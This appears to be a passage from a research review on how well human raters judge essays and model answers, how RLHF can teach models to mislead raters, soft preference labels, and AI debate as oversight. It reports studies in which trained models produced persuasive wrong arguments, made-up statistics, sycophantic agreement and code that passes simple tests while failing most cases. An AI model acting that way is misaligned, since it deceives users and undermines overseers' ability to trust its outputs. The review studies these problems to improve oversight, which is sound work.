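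Some of the larger effects may be partly justified. A misspelt word can suggest that the writer doesn't know it well, and the added errors included missing full stops, which a grader could reasonably count as bad grammar. The errors also lowered the trainees' score for arguments, which is harder to justify because the arguments were identical. In the first experiment, that score fell slightly, from 2.84 to 2.64 on a four-level scale.

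*Organisational quality of ESL argumentative essays* (2020) reports a similar experiment on features that are common in language model output. Some essays had clear paragraphs and twelve linking phrases, such as "in addition", which began sentences and added almost no content. The other versions had no paragraph breaks and three plain connectives. The 53 trainee teachers scored the well-organised versions higher on every scale, including spelling, although the number of spelling mistakes was the same. Organisation accounted for 20% of the variation in spelling scores that other factors in the analysis left unexplained, and for 35% of the equivalent variation in argument scores.

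Paragraph breaks make an argument easier to follow, so not all of the second figure is error. Organisation also affected the argument scores of weak essays more than those of strong ones. If the same held for model answers, signposting would help poor arguments most. The same article summarises a 2019 experiment in which Vögelin and colleagues varied vocabulary. Essays with more varied and sophisticated words scored higher for grammar, introductions and conclusions as well as for vocabulary.

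Halo effects also appear in essays that researchers have not altered. *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* analysed 6,300 judgements by 315 trainee teachers and found that both the language and the content of an essay influenced scores on other scales, so good content can earn undeserved credit for language. The trainees still ranked the essays fairly well. They were more accurate when they spent longer and switched more often between essays, but those who reported more experience of assessing texts tended to be less accurate. *Pursuing fair writing assessment* compared 200 trainees' scores for sixth-graders' stories with experts' scores and found that spelling and vocabulary were the main triggers of the halo effect.

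### Handwriting, grammar and type

Older experiments indicate how much these effects can change a mark. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined the results of 17 papers in which graders scored different versions of the same writing. The last column of the table shows where each average effect would place an essay that would otherwise rank in the middle of the class, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

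| Change to the essay | Comparisons | Average effect (standard deviations) | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school students | 5 | −1.03 | 15th |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 | 35th |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | 29th |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | 35th |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 32nd |

In most of the experiments on handwriting, spelling and grammar, graders were supposed to score the content, and few had any training in scoring. Most of the papers were of average quality. The researchers compared versions that were clearly good and clearly poor in the feature being tested, so the results can't show how many errors it takes before marks begin to fall.

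Unlike the other effects, typing lowered marks, even though typed text is easier to read than most handwriting and should benefit from processing fluency. Graham and colleagues describe an earlier study by Arnold and colleagues that suggests why. Graders in that study expected typed essays to be finished and polished and penalised those that weren't, but gave handwritten essays the benefit of the doubt. Typing may also make errors easier to spot. A neat appearance did not reliably raise marks, because graders also judged essays against what they expected from that kind of writing.

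### How sure graders are of their marks

All of this evidence concerns the marks graders give. It is hard to find studies that also ask graders how sure they are and compare their confidence with their accuracy.

The examinations group Cambridge Assessment ran a study with history and physics examiners for the GCSE, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, the examiners judged scripts originally graded A to C, with all the marks removed. They matched the original grade 40% of the time in history and about a quarter of the time in physics. Choosing at random among the three grades would have matched a third of the time, but nobody had told the examiners that the scripts fell in that range. In real grading, examiners can see the marks and talk to one another.

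*How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?* found that examiners' accuracy was significantly related to their confidence in both physics and history, whether they graded a single script or chose the better of two. Examiners were more confident when comparing scripts than when grading one, and comparison was slightly easier for them. History examiners were more confident in their grades than physics examiners, and they matched the original grades more often.

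These findings are evidence of resolution but not of calibration, because the examiners did not state probabilities. Accuracy was also measured as agreement with the original marking, which itself contained errors.

Nádas and Suto (2008), in *An exploration of self-confidence and insight into marking accuracy*, asked GCSE markers to estimate how accurately they had marked. The relationship between estimated and actual accuracy differed greatly between maths and physics markers. The markers were not grading essays, so the result is mainly a reason not to generalise from one subject to another.

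### Teachers who tried to recognise model-written essays

Deciding who wrote an essay is a different task from deciding how good it is, but authorship has a definite answer, so researchers can check raters' confidence against it directly.

In the 2024 study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, 89 trainee teachers in Germany each read four essays, two by students and two by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for one weak essay and one strong one. For each essay, the trainees said whether an AI had written it and gave their confidence, from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("very sure"). They were right 49% of the time and their confidence averaged 77%, so they were overconfident by about 28 percentage points.

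A second experiment tested 200 practising or former teachers, mostly from Britain and North America, who knew that some of the essays were AI-written but not how many. They were right 55% of the time, while their confidence averaged 80%. The table's confidence figure for each type of essay is the sum of coefficients from the paper's regression, which together reproduce the averages it reports.

| Essay | Judgements correct | Average confidence |
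|---|---|---|
| Weak, by a student | 83% | 81% |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 11% | 83% |
| Strong, by a student | 63% | 79% |
| Strong, by ChatGPT | 64.5% | 78% |

The teachers' accuracy ranged from 11% to 83%, but their confidence hardly varied. They were most confident, at 84%, when they wrongly attributed the weak ChatGPT essay to a student. Across all four essay types, their confidence averaged 79% when they were right and 81% when they were wrong. A difference that small may be due to chance, but their confidence clearly did not usefully distinguish their right judgments from their wrong ones.

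Every teacher judged the same weak ChatGPT essay, and it had a large influence on these results. It worked like the "deceptive" questions that Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about. Without it, the teachers' overconfidence would have been about 9 points instead of 25. The lower figure probably understates their overconfidence, since two thirds of the remaining essays were by students and the teachers tended to judge essays as student-written.

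Fleckenstein and colleagues describe the experienced teachers' confidence about student-written essays as fairly appropriate, because the teachers recognised 73% of them. But teachers don't know the true author when they state their confidence, and anyone who calls most essays student-written will be right about most of the student-written ones. Grouping the judgements by verdict is fairer. The teachers were more confident when they said "student" (82% confident, 54% correct) than when they said "AI" (76% confident, 58% correct), although their "student" verdicts were slightly less reliable.

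The teachers seem to have taken errors as a sign that a student wrote the essay. TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students’ Assignments?*, a guide from the association of English-language teachers, reports that teachers tend to do this. The cue is sensible if chatbots write cleanly, but it misled the teachers badly when the researchers asked ChatGPT to write a weak essay. The guide puts teachers' accuracy in studies of this kind at about 70% at best. Citing Waltzer, Pilegard and Heyman's *Can you spot the bot?* (2024), it adds that even judges who report high confidence are not necessarily accurate.

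Teachers are even worse at detecting AI writing when they have no reason to suspect it. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted AI-written work under invented student names without telling the markers, who failed to detect 94% of it, according to the education site EdTech Chronicle. The markers had not been asked to look for AI, so the result reflects their failure to suspect it more than their ability to recognise it.

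Fleckenstein's teachers also graded the essays from 1 to 7. The strong ChatGPT essay averaged 5.9 and the strong student essays 4.7, while the weak ChatGPT essay averaged 2.6 and the weak student essays 3.0. Teachers' beliefs about whether a student or an AI had written an essay made no clear difference to its grade. The strong ChatGPT essay may have scored higher because it was better, rather than because teachers were biased towards fluent machine prose. Experts had scored the student essays, but for ChatGPT's essays the researchers relied on their instructions to the model and on scoring software. The essays also date from 2023 or earlier, and teachers have seen far more model-written text since then.

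### From essays to model answers

The halo effect probably carries over to people who rate model answers. In essay grading, it appeared on scales that were meant to be separate and had written descriptions of each level, so giving raters a separate scale for factual accuracy is unlikely to stop style from influencing their ratings. Hosking and colleagues found that raters reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers, which is consistent with this. The error is also easier to identify when raters judge factual accuracy than when they grade essays, because good prose is part of what makes an essay good but doesn't make a factual claim true.

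The effect sizes don't carry over to model answers, because the experimenters compared clean essays with essays full of mistakes, and current language models rarely misspell anything. If every answer is equally polished, polish can't explain why a rater prefers one to another, though it could still raise confidence in all of them. Raters who see only polished answers might also stop giving credit for polish, much as graders came to expect more of typed essays. Essay experiments can't settle which of these happens with model answers.

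Teachers can usually follow a student's argument and judge it for themselves, yet spelling still influenced the trainees in these experiments. The influence may be stronger on raters who can't check a model's answer. Even in children's texts, deeper qualities are harder to judge. In *Judgment accuracy in primary school EFL writing assessment*, 200 trainee teachers agreed less with experts about coherence than about spelling or grammar.

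Examiners' confidence correlated with their accuracy when they graded ordinary exam scripts, a familiar task, but teachers' confidence was no guide to their accuracy when they tried to recognise AI-written essays, a new task in which one text had been written to resemble students' work. Familiarity is a plausible reason for the difference, although the two studies differed in much else. A rater who has learned from ordinary answers which ones to trust may likewise be more confident when they are right, until a model starts producing wrong answers that have the usual signs of right ones.

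## What training models on human approval does to raters' confidence

RLHF can unintentionally teach a model to give wrong answers that look right. It rewards answers that raters approve, and raters approve some answers only because they look correct.

The reward model learns to predict approval, so it learns to favour features that go with approval, such as an assured tone or a string of quotations. Training then moves the language model towards answers with high scores, and its mistakes come to have more of these features. A rater who was right to trust an assured tone before the model was trained this way may trust it too much afterwards.

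### How a small preference grows

Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In that version, the odds of a wrong answer $W$ against a correct answer $C$ to the same question change as follows:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(W)}{P_{\text{after}}(C)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(W)}{P_{\text{before}}(C)} \times e^{\beta (r_W - r_C)}$$

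Here $r_W$ and $r_C$ are the reward model's scores, and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that before training, a model gives a polished wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct answer 80% of the time, and the reward model scores the wrong answer 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer's share rises to 40%, and with $\beta = 2$, to 65%. The result also depends heavily on how often the model gave the wrong answer before training. If it did so only once in a thousand times, training with $\beta = 1$ would raise that to less than three in a thousand.

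Shapira and his co-authors apply this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. When training pressure is weak and the reward model can fit raters' preferences exactly, whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic depends on the log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% prefer it in the tenth, the average is negative and the reward favours correction.

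They also tested whether public reward models give higher scores to answers that endorse a user's false belief. For each question containing such a belief, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing it and 64 correcting it, and the reward models scored them. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement with the false belief as the number of answers grew, while on the rest it produced less. Training on approval can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which answers raters reward for a given question.

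*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that approval and misleading language rose together after RLHF. More than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, and all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked, including weasel words and unverified claims, became more frequent on one of the study's benchmarks. But satisfaction ratings do not measure how sure anyone was that a response was true.

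### When confidence becomes a training label

Developers usually record a rater's choice as 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other, which discards any doubt the rater had. They can keep that doubt by using a soft label, a number between 0 and 1. A rater who is 70% sure that answer A is better than answer B supplies the label 0.7.

Let $q$ be the soft label for A and $d = r_A - r_B$ the difference between the two rewards. Write $\sigma(d)$ for the reward model's predicted probability that raters prefer A, which follows from $d$ by the formula in the first section. Training reduces the loss

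$$L(d) = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - q$. It reaches zero when the predicted probability equals the label, which happens at

$$d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

so the best reward difference is the log-odds of the rater's confidence. The table applies this to a rater who prefers the wrong answer. Its last column combines the result with the earlier formula for how training changes a model's odds, taking $\beta = 1$.

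| Confidence that the wrong answer is better | Reward difference with the smallest loss | Wrong answer's odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

A mistake made at 95% confidence pushes the reward model toward a reward difference about seven times as large as a mistake made at 60% does. In practice, one pair rarely has this much influence, because the model must fit many pairs at once. If several raters label the same pair, the loss is smallest when the reward difference equals the log-odds of their average label, so one rater's confident mistake can cancel another's confident correct verdict.

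When raters' confidence is used as a soft label, training carries their overconfidence into the rewards. If a rater says 95% and 80% of those verdicts are correct, as with the persuasive outputs in the earlier example of one hundred answers, the calibrated label is 0.80 and the calibrated reward difference is 1.39. Using the rater's own figure more than doubles that difference. Soft labels also need resolution, meaning that raters are more confident when right than when wrong. Teachers trying to recognise ChatGPT's essays were about as confident when wrong as when right, and labels from such raters would weaken correct and incorrect verdicts equally.

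Several methods already give training something like a soft label, though few start from a rater's stated probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes two. One turns four levels of preference into the labels 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The other, from Meta's Llama 2, requires a wider gap in reward when a rater calls an answer "significantly better". The paper criticises both sets of numbers as arbitrary. The numbers also measure how much better an answer seems rather than how sure the rater is. A rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better, or suspect that it is far better without being able to check.

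*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a loss that multiplies the reward difference by $2q-1$, where $q$ is the pair's soft label. The factor is 0.9 for a pair labelled 0.95 and 0.1 for a pair labelled 0.55. This gave better results than training on ordinary labels, but the researchers simulated the soft labels with a language model. With human labels, the method would reduce the effect of mistakes that raters were unsure about, but mistakes they were confident about would keep almost their full weight.

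Other researchers use votes. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the label is the share of annotators (raters who label training data) who preferred an answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also builds labels from several annotators' choices. Vote shares and confidence can differ widely. If ten annotators each feel 60% sure that A is better, all ten vote for A and the label becomes 1. The label is also 1 if A contains a persuasive error that leads all ten to prefer it.

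### Raters before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to recognise. It compares the same model before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, the model answered questions about texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each output and could consult the text. The second task used programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Raters did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training, and no rater saw the same question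 twice.

The researchers trained the text model separately with two reward models. One was trained on human judgements collected for Khan and colleagues' debate research, and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for them, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

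| | Texts, task-specific reward | Texts, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Raters approved more outputs after the model was trained on human approval, although the share of correct outputs barely rose. Their error rate also rose in all three comparisons, so the extra approval made their judgements worse rather than correcting excessive suspicion. The false positive rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain them.

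Less effort doesn't explain the result. Raters used the full three minutes on texts in both conditions. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The raters also weren't unusually gullible, since Wen and colleagues had dismissed ten of the 45 people first hired for the text task, especially those who agreed blindly with the model.

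Raters judged the probability that each output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. After the model was trained on human approval, raters of texts assigned 100% to more of the wrong outputs. Raters of programs mainly assigned 75% to more of the wrong outputs, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of errors.

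Wen and colleagues call these confidence results preliminary. Raters could choose only five values, and their pay discouraged them from choosing 50%, so a rater who reported 75% may not have been 75% confident. The researchers also did not compare raters' stated confidence with the share of judgments that were correct at each confidence level. The experiment therefore shows that raters became more confident in wrong outputs, but it does not measure how much their calibration worsened.

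The raters' comments and tests suggest why they became more confident. Before training, the text model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its false evidence was more plausible. In one case it made up economic statistics, which a rater cited as the reason for agreeing.

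The programs are more troubling because the raters did check them. Incorrect programs from before training typically failed a rater's first test. Some incorrect programs from after training passed every test a rater wrote, and their tangled structure made the mistake hard to find by reading the code. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's full test set, while the version from before training passed 58% and was easier to reject. Passing a few simple tests is ordinarily good evidence that a program works, but it is much weaker evidence once training has selected programs for passing simple tests.

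Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for being correct. The share of correct outputs rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the approval-based rewards. Raters often chose "unsure" for the text model's wrong answers, since nothing in training had improved its arguments. On programs, the researchers describe raters as becoming more confident and better calibrated, though the limits on the confidence reports apply here too. If the training itself was sound, the comparison suggests that the choice of reward caused the difference.

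### The missing text

While trying to build on this experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* During training, the software cut each long text to fewer than 500 tokens. In their check of the shortened texts, GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the text.

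A model in this position can seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so arguing well is almost the only way to raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed one of the three set-ups, the one that used texts and the general reward model. They supplied the full texts, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

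In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the other changes but cut the texts again. Accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, so the run did not show reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. Their summary attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the older model or the answer format contributed. The run also does not rule out persuasion, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may be learning to argue better.

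The original authors replied that the limits were deliberate and realistic. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates did not see the full story. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies without a leading laboratory's computing power may face the same limits. They maintained that the model's misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

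This is a fair defence of giving the reward model less information than the language model, since raters often know less than the system they judge. It is a weaker defence of withholding the text altogether, because Khan and colleagues' judges saw quotations that software had checked against the story, and in debates they also heard an opponent. It does not cover the language model's own missing text, because research on weak supervision concerns models that have more information than their raters, and this model usually had too little to answer. The original paper also did not mention the shortened texts, so its readers could not take them into account.

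Chandna and colleagues did not rerun Wen and colleagues' human study, in which raters had the full text in front of them and still accepted wrong outputs more often after the model was trained. That result holds regardless of how the model came to write those outputs. However, the text experiment no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect on raters when the necessary information is available.

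The repaired run cannot settle that claim either, because the false positive rate covers only wrong answers, and 28% of the repaired model's answers were still wrong. Suppose raters' false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that raters accepted would still have fallen from 24% to 20% of all answers, even though each mistake had become more convincing.

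The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the software shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions, compared with nearly all the texts. But it also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters struggled to read. Nobody has repeated this experiment without the limits. The experiment's reward was also a stand-in for human approval, so the result is better evidence about training on raters' usual checks than about training on their judgements.

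### Annotators who say how sure they are

Studies that compare preference annotators' confidence with known answers before and after RLHF are hard to find, though some recent projects collect annotators' confidence. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked six annotators to compare 150 pairs of conversations between a user and an AI agent. Three annotators judged each pair on one criterion, such as friendliness or clarity, and marked their choice as a guess, a leaning or a certainty.

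Chang and colleagues used average confidence as a rough measure of how hard each pair was to judge, but this measure may not have been sensitive. The researchers instructed the agent to perform better in one conversation of each pair, then used two language models to discard pairs that did not show the intended difference. The annotators' majority matched the intended ranking in 85% of the 104 remaining pairs and about half of the 46 discarded ones. Yet average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was only 0.02 higher in the remaining pairs than in all 150. Some discarded pairs may have shown a clear difference in the opposite direction, which would justify confidence, but annotators should have guessed more often on pairs with no visible difference.

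Developers can also use raters' confidence to decide which judgments to check again. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators could mark their confidence as low, medium or high, and the researchers used these marks only to select low-confidence pairs for review. This catches mistakes that annotators were unsure about, but if a persuasive report misleads an annotator who feels confident, the mistake enters the training data without this review.

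Annotators may not reliably recognize even their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice. On four of each person's 20 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these 200 trials. One person had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

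Participants who missed the switch may still have had a preference, since the page no longer showed the two responses side by side. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, for example by describing it afterwards. The experiment shows that an annotator's fluent explanation is weak evidence of a considered choice, but it did not measure participants' confidence.

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by reversing 30% of the labels in a training set. For the smaller of two reward models, reversing the labels on the pairs with the narrowest gaps in reward changed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% for the pairs with the widest gaps. This result is compatible with the arithmetic of soft labels, in which confident mistakes do the most damage, because Wu used ordinary labels, which give a hesitant choice the same weight as a certain one. Wu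 also reversed every label among the close pairs, a higher error rate than any real group of annotators would produce. Soft labels would reduce the damage on close pairs if annotators recognised them as close.

### Questions with no correct answer

Much preference data concerns whether a reply is kind, harmful or politically balanced. These questions have no agreed answer to compare a rater's confidence with, so calibration in the usual sense does not apply. Annotators also often disagree on such data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset, annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference.

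Researchers can still test whether an annotator agrees with their own earlier judgement. Someone who would choose A 75% of the time should be 75% confident that they would choose it next time, although two separate choices would match only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). An annotator who claims to be 95% sure but often reverses the choice is overconfident about their own preference, whether or not A is the better output.

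Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using ratings on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, an annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded request for much the same thing.

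The researchers divide unstable ratings by probable cause. The annotator may have no opinion, or may form one on the spot from whatever seems important. Some ratings result from confusion about the task, and a few reflect a real opinion that has not yet settled. The researchers sorted 44 repeated PRISM ratings into these groups and attributed 57% to having no opinion. They chose only inconsistent ratings, so this figure does not describe annotators' ratings in general.

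In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and removing them changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. Some lenient annotators may hold a view that deserves to count, even if they express it inconsistently.

Repeated ratings could help developers decide how much weight to give a soft label, but they would not reveal persuasion that works every time. An annotator who always mistakes a warm tone for good advice will give the same confident verdict each time, so a weakness that annotators share would look like a settled preference.

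## Whether hearing two opposing arguments improves calibration

When two models debate, each has an incentive to point out what the other got wrong or left out, so an opponent might expose a persuasive error that repeated ratings would miss. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed the procedure in 2018, hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one.

Hearing two opposing arguments may help a judge choose the correct answer more often. It won't necessarily improve calibration, because the judge's confidence may rise more than their accuracy does.

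### How an opponent could help

In consultancy, the judge's main problem is evidence that never comes up. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies that led human judges to a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to fit and avoided the ones that would have settled the question. When no contrary evidence appeared, judges couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

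A simple model shows what this does to confidence. Suppose the advocate's answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, no decisive evidence against it exists. If it is wrong, such evidence exists, and $h$ is the chance that the judge never sees it. When none has appeared by the end,

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{no contrary evidence seen}) = \frac{1}{1+h}$$

If a consultant can hide the evidence against a wrong answer 90% of the time, a judge who has seen none should be only 53% sure that the answer is right. An opponent who finds and presents such evidence four times out of five reduces the chance that it stays hidden to 20%. If this opponent presents none, the judge can be 83% sure, because the opponent would probably have presented some if the answer were wrong.

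A judge who knows $h$, the probability that the evidence stays hidden, is calibrated under both procedures but less confident after a consultancy. Miscalibration comes from getting $h$ wrong. A trusting judge who assumes that a consultant can hide the evidence only 30% of the time will report 77% confidence but be right 53% of the time. A capable opponent lowers the true $h$ towards what this judge already assumes, so confidence and accuracy move closer together. A weak opponent can harm calibration if the judge trusts it too much. If the evidence stays hidden 60% of the time but the judge assumes the opponent finds it 80% of the time, the judge will report 83% confidence and be right about 63% of the time.

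### Debates between people

In two early papers from 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, obtained the first positive result. Their 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The set-up resembled that of Khan and colleagues, with a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read and software that marked genuine quotations. Judges gave a probability for each answer after every round, decided when to stop, and learned the correct answer afterwards. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

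| | Judgements | Correct | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

With human debaters, judges were more accurate and better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, with calibration errors of 0.11 and 0.17 respectively. Part of each error is noise. If judgements were spread evenly over five bands of confidence, even a perfectly calibrated judge would average an error of about 0.06 on the 154 debate judgements and 0.07 on the 96 consultancy judgements. The difference in sample size therefore explains little of the gap, although chance may explain some of it. Consultancies also began about four months after debates did, so the mix of participants and their experience differed too.

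Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in debates between people and overconfident in consultancies with people. Above 90%, they were overconfident under every procedure. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Debate helped least when judges were most confident, which is when an organisation would be most inclined to accept a verdict without checking it.

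Another measure shows the effect of this overconfidence more clearly. Michael and colleagues calculated how much the judges learned, in bits, as the rise in $\log_2$ of the probability they gave to the correct answer. Confident mistakes lower this score sharply. In debates between people, judges gained about 0.09 bits per round over an average of 2.7 rounds, or roughly 0.24 bits in all. A judge who began at 50% and reported 84%, the judges' overall accuracy, after every debate would have gained 0.37 bits. In consultancies with people, where overall accuracy was 74%, a judge who always reported that figure would have gained 0.17 bits. The real judges gained only about 0.01 bits per round over four rounds, or roughly 0.04 in all. Under both procedures, judges would have scored higher by always reporting their overall accuracy than by reporting how sure they felt.

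Judges of human debates were more accurate than judges of human consultancies, even though they saw less of the story (3.5% of the text against 5.8%). This is some evidence that the opponent's silence explains their higher accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent who has read the whole story does not challenge it.

The GPT-4 results fit this explanation. With the same stories and quotation tool, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. An opponent this poor at finding evidence leaves $h$ high, and debate showed no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was also worse than people at deceiving judges. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were wrong 13% of the time with GPT-4 and 40% of the time with a human. When GPT-4 defended the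 right answer, judges were right 74% of the time.

### Debates between stronger models

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and chose the most persuasive of 16 arguments it generated at each turn. Their judges were 88% accurate after debates and 78% accurate after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

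These judges were underconfident after debates. In the debates without questions from the judge, 88% of all judgements were right, as were 94% of the 65% that passed the 75% confidence threshold, so about 77% of the judgements below the threshold must have been right. The confidence scale may have contributed because it stopped at 95%, which prevented these judges from reporting the near-certainty that was most misleading in the debates between people.

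The lower Brier scores after debates partly reflect the judges' higher accuracy, so they are weak evidence of better calibration. But the scores varied less from judge to judge in debates than in consultancies, where judges differed greatly in how well they coped with a consultant defending the wrong answer.

### What happens as the models become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues found that making the models more persuasive had opposite effects in the two procedures. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge because testing so many versions on people would have been impractical. For each turn, a model wrote several arguments, and another model that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. This let the researchers raise persuasiveness without knowing which answer was right, much as RLHF raises raters' approval.

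More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Both sides argued better, but the side with the correct answer gained more. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so the extra selection mainly helps them defend wrong ones better.

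A smaller test with human judges gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models, people became less accurate after debates, and the gap between their accuracy with right and wrong consultants narrowed. But people found the two weaker models about equally persuasive, while the model judges had rated one far above the other. People and models evidently differ in what persuades them. They also differ in confidence, since GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident on the same debates that left people underconfident. Results from model judges are therefore a poor guide to how greater persuasiveness would affect people's calibration.

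### Claims people already have opinions about

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges' initial confidence was within five points of 50% in 91% of debates, since the debates were about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, on which hardly anyone has a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges with strong opinions, so they used claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

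The researchers recruited 68 people in the United States as judges. Half accepted mainstream science on the subject, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and answered again. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

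| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Score for always stating the group's accuracy | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |
| Difference | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

The third row gives the score of an imaginary judge who has the same accuracy as the real judges and always reports that accuracy as their confidence. In Murphy's decomposition, the last row is miscalibration minus resolution. It is positive in every column, so miscalibration worsened the real judges' scores more than resolution improved them.

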